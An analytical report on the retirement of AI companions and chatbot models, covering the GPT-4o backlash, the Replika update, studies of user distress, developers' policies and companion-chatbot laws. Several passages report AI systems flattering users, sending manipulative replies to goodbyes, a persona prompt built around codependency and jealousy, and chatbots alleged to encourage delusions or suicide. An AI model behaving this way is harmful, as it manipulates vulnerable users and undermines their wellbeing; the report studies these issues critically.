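On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It gave them no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out, and their old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Within hours, users were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

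OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August all paying users had it back by default. Altman also wrote that if OpenAI ever removed the model, "we will give plenty of notice" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

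The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of what users lost. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them couldn't have chosen the model. For every hundred million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people a day. The figure also doesn't measure how much each of them relied on the model. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

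The replacements were also imperfect. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* says GPT-5.2 was believed to set firmer boundaries around some kinds of engagement, which attached users were unlikely to see as an improvement. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reports that programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface, but that fans found this version less communicative than the one they had used. Users who had settled on GPT-5.1 lost that model too on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

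### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the themes.

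These are shares of posts by people who had joined a protest, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT users were attached. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. Still, some users described losing a particular individual. One had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Demands for rights or a say in the decision appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief did not rise similarly. This suggests that the protesters objected both to losing a companion and to not being consulted. A company can do something about the second complaint even when it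 has good reason to remove the model.

### The Replika update of 2023

Replika's users had a similar experience two years earlier. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

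*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compares 12,793 posts on those forums from before and after the change. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Daily posting also quadrupled, so some of the increase may have come from different people posting rather than the same people feeling worse. But when the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it.

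The same researchers then asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. One group imagined that the companion turned cold and rejected them, and the other imagined that it stayed the same. Half of each group also read that they could restore the old companion. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
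|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced mourning but left it well above the level for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. In another experiment, a companion that had only become better at understanding language caused a little more mourning than an unchanged one (21 points against 14). A developer therefore can't assume that attached users will welcome a better model. But nobody in these experiments lost a companion, and people aren't always good at predicting their own grief.

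### Comparing many endings

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) describes 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion, from a new message limit to a complete shutdown. Safety or legal requirements contributed to 15 of them. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats.

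For the 19 cases with enough data, they gathered about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that projects an existing trend forward and looks for a break in it. Simplified, their model was:

expected level = baseline + earlier trend + background changes + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

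The study used three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to estimate the background changes. The last two terms apply only after the disruption, and the jump is the immediate effect.

In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the margin of error for suicidal thoughts includes no change. If 2% of posts had previously expressed suicidal thoughts, a 12% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. Do and colleagues also compared cases with and without four features.

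| Feature of the disruption | Cases out of 30 | Additional immediate rise in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or restricted something that supported the relationship | 22 | Suicidal thoughts 46%, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% |
| No practical help for users | 22 | Loneliness 49%, depression 8% |
| No adequate warning | 20 | None detected |
| Directly affected especially vulnerable users | 9 | None detected |

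The figure for practical help and loneliness could be anywhere from 7% to 108%. The study also tracks forums, not individuals, and it mostly included changes that users had publicly complained about. The study gives some reason to think practical help matters. With only 19 cases, its failure to detect an effect of warning is weak evidence that warning is useless.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people cope with losing an AI companion. They used a language model to find 86,551 posts about such endings in five Reddit communities, then read about 800, stopping when further posts added nothing new. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly fed saved conversations into a new one without success and wrote, "I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw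 the loss as final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on, though the researchers' summary also lists repeated repair attempts among this group.

This need not conflict with the finding that an option to restore the companion reduces mourning, because having that option is different from vaguely hoping that the company will relent or that the right prompt will revive the companion. A company can offer the option while it lasts but should avoid encouraging the hope. Altman's remark in August 2025 that OpenAI would watch usage may have encouraged it, because it gave users a reason to think that they could save GPT-4o by using it more.

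### The power to rewrite a relationship

Lange argues that the problem exists before any update. In an ordinary friendship, what each friend says comes from that friend, and no outsider can decide how either of them behaves or replace one of them while the friendship continues. A companion app meets none of these conditions, because the company determines how the companion behaves, can change it at any time and can replace it with a different model under the same name.

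Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". If a friend turns cold, the widower can ask her why, and she has to answer or refuse to. Asking a model that turns cold is pointless, because the company made the decision and isn't part of the conversation. Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano supplies. Lange argues that even if Roxane had known, she couldn't have held Christian answerable for Cyrano's words, and speaking to Christian wouldn't have reached Cyrano. By the same reasoning, disclosure in the terms of service doesn't solve the problem.

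On this view, the power alone isn't wrong, but there is a reason, though one that can be outweighed, against combining it with features that lead people to expect commitment, such as a name, a memory and months of apparent concern. Lange applies a weaker version to general assistants when their makers can foresee companion use and let it continue.

The imbalance is real, but probably fewer users form such expectations than the argument implies. Lange holds that the design produces these expectations whatever users believe about the model. Yet the widower could treat the model as a diary that replies, and miss it badly, without thinking that anyone had broken a commitment to him. Companies can also be held accountable outside the conversation. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, although a single grieving user without a public campaign would have had little chance of getting it to do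 so.

Users would not be better off if companies gave up the power to change a model's personality. OpenAI used that power in April 2025 to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The argument therefore supports limits on how a company uses the power, roughly as Lange proposes.

### A café, a therapist and a television series

If the café where the widower has eaten breakfast for ten years closes, he loses a routine and some company. The owner should probably give a few weeks' warning, but nobody thinks she has to keep it open for his sake. Attachment and loss are not enough to create a duty of continued service. An important difference from AI companionship is that a café manager can set a barista's hours and the menu but, as Lange points out, can't rewrite the barista's manner overnight, as a developer can with a companion's.

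A retiring therapist owes more because she has invited her patients to rely on her. She may retire even if they will grieve, but she should tell them well ahead, use the last sessions to talk about the ending and help them find another therapist. Wanting more time for her own life is reason enough for her to retire. As far as anyone knows, a model has no such reason, so a company has to justify retiring it by cost, safety or the quality of the replacement.

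When a therapist leaves, her patients know that they are starting again with someone new. When GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5, it was as if a stranger had taken over in the middle of a session. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Fans of a cancelled television series can be heartbroken too, and its writers had complete power over the characters the fans loved. Yet the studio owes them little beyond, perhaps, a decent ending. Lange attributes this to the lack of a long two-way exchange that would lead each fan to expect commitment. Fans can also rewatch the old episodes, whereas users can't get new replies from a saved chat.

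These cases suggest that a developer owes users more the more it has invited them to rely on it. Replika advertised a companion that is "Always here to listen and talk", so its duties are closer to a therapist's than to a studio's. The duties of a general assistant's developer usually start closer to a café's. But OpenAI owed its users more in February 2026 than it had six months earlier, because by then it had seen how attached some of them were and had promised them notice.

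### What a company could offer

Giving notice is easy, and there are reasons to do it besides reducing distress. Someone with a few weeks' warning can save conversations, finish a project and say goodbye. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users who were warned felt less loss than those whose AI interaction ended suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI's fifteen days of notice technically kept its promise, but that was hardly "plenty" for people who had used the model for a year or more.

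Running the old and new models side by side for a transition period lets people get used to the new one while they can still return to the old. OpenAI already offers something like this to organisations. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can turn on older models for a limited time while they adapt their work. A widower who spends his evenings talking to a model has at least as strong a claim to a transition period as a marketing department that has tuned its prompts. The company should announce the end date at the start to avoid giving users false hope.

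Companies can also let users export their chats at little expense, and people have a strong claim to words they wrote. Inflection gave users of its assistant Pi export tools when it turned to business customers. An export preserves a record but not the companion, and some people will use it to keep trying to recreate the companion. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer, random factors in training make a personality like GPT-4o's impossible to reproduce. A company shouldn't suggest that users can carry the same companion over to its next model.

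Continued access would help attached users most, but a duty to provide it is the hardest to defend. No company can run every model forever, just as a therapist's patients can't make her keep working until they feel ready for her to stop. But a company can avoid implying that access will be permanent. Lange argues that a developer should either honor a line such as "I'll always be here for you" or train the model not to say it. Replika sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99, and customers who bought one before the company removed a feature they had paid for have an ordinary claim to a refund, whatever anyone thinks of their relationship with the chatbot.

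Users are also owed an honest explanation, including any safety concerns. Small reports that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, but OpenAI mentioned only usage and improvements in the model's retirement notice. Outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuits influenced the decision. If they did, OpenAI should have told users, because a warning about the model might change how they judge advice it had already given them. The explanation should come from the company, not the character. A companion that said it was frightened of being switched off would give users a false reason to feel guilty just as they were trying to let go.

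### Attachment as an obstacle to safety

If attached users can prevent a company from removing a model, companies have a reason to make users attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) argues that attachment makes later safety changes commercially and politically difficult, so providers may keep old models running for too long. In 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts expressed attachment. The sample is small and drawn from people already discussing the change, but OpenAI quickly reversed the removal, which fits the argument. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

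OpenAI also benefited commercially from the reversal, since users had to pay to get GPT-4o back. That is a serious objection to indefinite access, but it hardly applies to notice, exports and explanations, which cost the company money and earn it nothing. A company could remove most of the commercial benefit of a transition period by giving existing users free access to the old model until the announced date.

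The objection is strongest when the model is dangerous. Some people may have gained from GPT-4o. A psychologist told Fortune (2026) that socially ostracised or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. But these benefits can't justify exposing other users to a model that might encourage them to harm themselves. If the danger is serious and the company can't fix it quickly, it should withdraw the model at once and direct users to human help. The case for withdrawing it quickly is weaker if the only concern is that contented adults are too fond of it, since removing it for their own good would be paternalistic.

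Between these extremes, a company can reduce access in stages. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered the ban necessary, but they report that some users still described the loss as "absolute hell". A fifteen-year-old who has stopped seeing friends may be safer without his companion, but he will need someone to talk to the week it disappears.

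When a company recognises that a personality is risky, it can also close it to new users that day, because they do not yet rely on it, and give existing users a fixed period to stop using it. If OpenAI had done this with GPT-4o in August 2025, no new users would have become attached to it during its last six months.

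## What developers and lawmakers now count

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that comfort from a model can be good for people, and both limit how their models may provide it. Companies that sell companionship claim greater benefits. Lawmakers have mostly written rules against particular dangers, especially suicide and harm to children, rather than addressing the benefits.

### Anthropic's constitution

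When a request might do harm, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh the harm against the benefits, which include "emotional or psychological value" alongside educational, creative and economic value. Comfort is therefore a reason for Claude to help, though one that can be outweighed, and they don't say how much weight it should get.

They are more specific about harm. Its weight depends on how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether the person consented and how vulnerable they are. If the widower asks for a letter in his wife's voice, he has consented and the letter affects nobody else, but he is vulnerable and it might make her death harder to accept. The constitution leaves Claude to judge whether to write it. The letter wouldn't break the constitution's honesty rules, which cover Claude's sincere assertions, not a role the user has asked it to play.

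Claude should not tell even white lies, which almost always rules out comfort that depends on a lie. Askell and Carlsmith imagine someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asking whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared, rather than claim that nothing would have helped. This truthful answer may comfort the owner less than a lie would.

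Askell and Carlsmith want honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, though it is not one of the constitution's seven, which Claude must never break whatever the benefits. Those seven cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, and none concerns companionship. A business that builds a product on Claude may give it another name and personality, but may not have it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

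Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship does them good, not out of compulsion. A model can meet this standard without being capable of friendship, because the standard concerns the user's reasons for returning. But it is hard to apply, because a model with memory may have a record that the widower has come back every night this month and still usually can't tell whether he feels compelled to. They also hope that people will leave conversations feeling better off, though most warm chatbots can make people feel that way for an hour.

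Anthropic counts lawsuits and bad publicity among the harms Claude should avoid, which could push the model to quickly refer people to professionals. Askell and Carlsmith try to prevent this by insisting that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations would come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. They offer this as their current understanding of training, not as an experimental result.

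Anthropic has described one case in which it had to trade warmth against candour. It gave three models from late 2025 a broad set of old conversations in which earlier Claude models may have been sycophantic, and had them continue the conversations. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus, accepting somewhat less correction in return for a manner people found more comfortable. The low scores may exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic didn't select conversations that had gone wrong. In a separate test with long simulated conversations, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1.

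### OpenAI and warmth without an inner life

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (Jang, 2025) set out OpenAI's thinking while Jang led its work on model behaviour. A model's steady attention can give lonely or upset people a feeling of companionship and of being heard, which Jang calls "real needs". Jang worries most that if millions of people leave the work of listening and soothing to endlessly patient systems, they may come to expect something different from each other. No single user would notice that harm, and a trial of individual users would probably miss it.

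Jang distinguishes whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems. OpenAI prioritizes the second question because it affects users directly and researchers can study it. Jang thinks the company largely controls how alive a model seems to users, through the examples and tone it rewards in post-training.

Jang would let a model use familiar words such as "think" and "remember", but would not give it a fictional past, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". Jang wants ChatGPT to be warm by default without seeking an emotional bond. It may answer "I'm doing well" when a user asks how it is, because the exchange is small talk, and constant reminders that it has no feelings are tiresome. A strict reader of Anthropic's rule against white lies might object, but few people take that answer literally.

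One reader, signing as Starling, replied that OpenAI was being inconsistent. Starling argued that if the model is only code, the company has no reason to interfere with what it writes, and if it is more than code, the company should let relationships with it develop naturally. This argument fails because Jang's reason for interfering is the model's effect on people, and code can affect people, as it does in a slot machine. Starling argues more convincingly that adults who understand what they are doing deserve respect, and that age checks could protect children without making the model blander for everyone else.

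### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to this report's definition of dependence, and it does not include ordinary affection.

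OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

The estimate is fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Imagine 100,000 users, of whom 150 are worryingly attached. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 120. If it also wrongly flags just 0.2% of everyone else, it adds about 200 people who are fine:

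flagged users = (0.8 × 150) + (0.002 × 99,850) ≈ 320, or 0.32%

The detector would flag more than twice as many people as had a problem. If a company used it to make its model less warm towards flagged users, most of the users affected would have nothing wrong.

OpenAI then trained a new version of GPT-5 to respond better in these conversations, and checked it in three ways.

| Check | Compared with | Result |
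|---|---|---|
| Estimate from live use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 97% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in hard conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The improvement was smaller in the clinicians' assessment than in the automated grader's, though the clinicians compared the new model with a different one. All three checks measure whether replies look right, not whether users later saw more of their friends or felt less lonely.

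Clinicians also disagreed about which replies looked right, agreeing with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements across OpenAI's tests on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Some of that agreement would have come by chance. Two raters who each approve 80% of replies at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and two who each approve half will agree 50% of the time. So experts can identify a very bad reply, but their judgement is an unreliable guide to exactly how warm a good one should be.

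OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI "more than real people". The reply says the model is glad the user enjoys their talks, that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes these conversations easier. The fifteen-year-old might need to hear all of that. A woman who is too ill to leave her house could find the line about deserving connection with others painful. The question is useful in her case because her answer would show that the model had misjudged her.

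### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied the 2025 update, already instructed the model to support and respect users' real-world relationships. It also forbade the model from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, a rule that no user or business can override.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Comfort is not on the list, and care does not require it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on, all of which a model could do without being warm.

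Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For the widower, this would favour a model that helps him work out what to say to his son over one that becomes the only adviser he trusts. It gives OpenAI a reason to worry about dependence even when the user is content.

OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. Emotional benefit can still influence the model this way, since many people prefer a manner that comforts them. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A model could therefore learn that the widower likes gentle replies and give them, but it should not agree with him just because it thinks he wants agreement.

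In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but regretted the removal of passages about kindness and loving humanity. Mowshowitz objects that these are not matters of style. The disagreement affects how comfort should count. A developer can leave a style for users to request, but if kindness is a value, the developer has a reason to build a kind model for the majority of users, who never touch the settings.

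The new Spec also deals with what users would want on reflection. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to raise overlooked consequences and help a user think. But if the model expects the user to change their mind later, it must not act as though they already have. Suppose a woman says she is cancelling a weekend with friends to stay in and talk to the model. It can remind her that she had been looking forward to the weekend, but then it has to accept her answer. This partly answers the worry about paternalism, because the model can use the company's guess about her reflective wishes to question her decision but not to overrule it.

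### Companies that sell companionship

Replika's website has advertised "The AI companion who cares", but its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, warned in a 2024 TED talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, that companions built to hold people's attention could do great damage. She proposed judging them by whether users flourish, which is close to Anthropic's stated aim. De Freitas and colleagues later found manipulative replies to 62 of 200 goodbyes on Replika, so at least part of the product evidently did not meet that standard.

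xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has shown much less caution. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious character named Ani. Users soon published what appeared to be Ani's system prompt, which put her in a "codependent relationship" with the user and made her extremely jealous. If the text was genuine, xAI had written in as a selling point what OpenAI measures as a failure. The company's owner, Elon Musk, predicted on X that AI companions would raise the birth rate and said that xAI would program them to do so. Musk gave no evidence for this.

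Character.AI presented its product as entertainment and told users in a notice to treat what characters say as fiction. When it announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chats, it said regulators had asked how such chats might affect teenagers even if content filters worked perfectly. The company accepted that the relationship itself, and not only the occasional shocking message, might be harmful.

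Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who confided in a character for years had probably not considered that a bankrupt company could sell those conversations.

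### What the lawsuits allege

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

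Some private plaintiffs directly blame a model's personality. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through humanlike empathy, memory and constant validation. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

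How much weight a court could give emotional benefit depends on the legal claim. In a deception case, it would not matter that other users felt less lonely, because the dispute is about whether the company misled people about safety. In a design defect case, a California court can ask under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers and whether a safer design was feasible. If courts apply that test to chatbots, which lawyers still dispute, OpenAI could argue that its model's warmth comforts many people. The plaintiffs could answer that a patient model that never validated a dangerous plan would have comforted them nearly as well.

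### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its company markets it, the law probably covers general assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video-game characters and voice assistants.

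Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

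The three-hour reminder will miss most companion use. Sahandi and Banks's social users averaged 47 minutes a day. A fifteen-year-old could talk to a companion for two hours every evening and give up all his friends without ever seeing the reminder. If he did see it, he would very likely learn nothing new from it.

An early draft of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement. A companion that tells an adult "I get so lonely here without you" therefore does not break California's companion chatbot rules, although general consumer law might still apply.

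New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, for users of every age. Illinois has forbidden companies to offer therapy by AI since August 2025. A company there may sell an AI companion that talks with users about their grief, but it may not sell the same conversation as treatment, however much it helps.

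The European Union comes closest to a ban on manipulation itself. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. If those conditions are met, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the comfort it gives. But significant harm is a high threshold. The "one more thing" reply kept people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment for an extra 82 seconds, which is too little to count as significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that hundreds of such conversations had caused it or were likely to.

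### Where weighing stops, especially for minors

| Company or law | What it leaves open for adults | What it rules out for everyone | What it adds for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How warm to be and when to mention other support | Manipulation; passing as human when someone sincerely asks | No under-18s on Claude.ai |
| OpenAI | Tone and how to encourage other relationships | Encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania | A separate ChatGPT for Teens |
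| Character.AI | Open-ended chats, including romance | Content against its site rules | No open-ended chats |
| California, SB 243 | Affection, flattery and appeals to stay | Operating without a suicide protocol; misleading people about whether it is human | Break reminders; limits on sexual material |
| European Union, Article 5 | Influence that is unlikely to do significant harm | Harmful manipulation | Harmful exploitation of age |

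For adults, these rules mostly restrict how a model may give comfort. A developer may decide that the widower's calmer evening justifies a warmer reply, as long as the reply doesn't deceive him or put him in danger. The laws don't require the developer to consider his calm at all, and a company wouldn't break any of them by building the coldest model on the market.

Developers often exclude children through age limits, without weighing the comfort each child might get. Anthropic bars under-18s from its Claude.ai app because it considers them more likely to be harmed, and Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to them. A company can value a teenager's relief and still adopt a flat rule if it concludes that the risks are greater across the age group, since a model is bad at judging which fifteen-year-olds would be fine. The rule will be wrong for some teenagers, such as those with no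 safe adult at home.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave more weight to such losses when he vetoed Assembly Bill 1064 in October 2025. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Almost any language model is foreseeably capable of flattery. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely.

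OpenAI offers teenagers a separate version of ChatGPT, which lets it keep some of the benefit if that version is safe enough. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it extensively and concluded that it isn't, finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Flat rules also depend on knowing who is a child. Anthropic asks users to affirm that they are 18 and uses a classifier to flag anyone who mentions being younger. Staff can then close the account. But a fifteen-year-old who ticks the box and never mentions his age gets the adult model, so its default personality has to be one that would do him little harm.

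## Weighing the benefit against the risks

Suppose a developer has a warm, honest model that listens patiently and remembers what users have told it, but never claims to have feelings. The developer is considering a more attached version that would message users every evening to ask about their day and tell them it looks forward to their talks. Some users would be happier with it, others would see less of their friends, and a few would be seriously harmed. The developer has to choose one version as the default.

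### Comparing two available designs

The developer should credit the attached version only with the comfort it provides beyond what the warm version would. Showing that people feel better after using the attached version isn't enough, because the warm version would also comfort most of them. The developer should treat harm the same way. If the widower would have turned down the same three invitations with either version, the attached one wasn't the reason he missed those evenings.

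Researchers have seldom measured this difference. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest, but its main results compare warm models with cold ones, not with the ordinary setting in between. Making an already friendly model warmer is a smaller change, so it would probably add less enjoyment and less attachment than the trial found. It would probably also bring little lasting benefit, since the researchers detected none even from the larger change.

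The warm version may do harm too. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 posts about AI companions in seven Reddit communities. Posts about AI soulmates described emotional support, but also manipulation, distress and strong attachment. Yet posts about AI coaches and guardians, which gave people practical help, more often contained signs of addiction, such as disrupted daily life and damage to offline relationships. The researchers inferred this from the posts, and people with problems may post more, so the study can't show how common these harms are. But a developer shouldn't assume a version is safe because it isn't romantic.

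The comparison also depends on what users would otherwise do. Some users who want an attached companion would get one from a rival company if the developer didn't offer it. If the rival's app had the same effects, these users would get the same comfort and suffer the same harm either way, so the developer should leave them out of both the benefits and the risks. Developers can use these users to justify building such a companion only if the rival's app would be worse for them.

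A short trial may miss users who become attached slowly. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, 331 people were still using chatbots at the second survey. The number who described their relationship with a chatbot at least partly as companionship had risen from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. The study can't show that the chatbots' design caused this. Another 108 people had stopped using Character.AI by then, and a developer that surveyed only current users would not learn why people like them left.

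### Four ways to decide

The developer could add up every benefit and harm and choose the version of the personality with the better total. This method counts the effects on everyone. Any rule that leaves something out will sometimes favour the version that makes people's lives worse overall, and its defenders have to explain why that is acceptable. But adding everything up can require the developer to keep a lie. Suppose the model falsely tells users that it looks forward to their talks, which slightly pleases two million people and leads a few hundred to cancel visits to their families. If the total came out positive, the developer would have to keep the lie, and each additional person it fooled would strengthen the case for doing so.

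A developer could avoid this by excluding any benefit that rests on deception or manipulation before weighing the rest. The widower may enjoy the evening message because he likes being asked about his day, and because he half believes that the model has been waiting for him. The developer would count only the first pleasure. A company shouldn't be able to defend deceiving or manipulating users by pointing out how happy it made them, any more than a fraudster who writes love letters for money can.

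This method works badly for a woman who gets through a terrible night because she wrongly believes that the model would grieve for her. Her relief would count for nothing, so the developer could withdraw the model overnight without recognising any loss. The developer can avoid this mistake by counting such relief when it withdraws a model, though not when it designs one. A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the method ignores the pleasure people get from a lie but doesn't forbid the lie. The developer could still choose the attached version if its evening messages helped enough people.

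A developer could set fixed limits that rule out false claims of feeling and making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, whatever comfort these bring, and weigh benefits against harms only among the designs that remain. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives a reason to want such limits even when breaking one would do some good. People want to avoid certain kinds of treatment and to be confident that they will avoid them. Scanlon follows Mill in calling this confidence "security".

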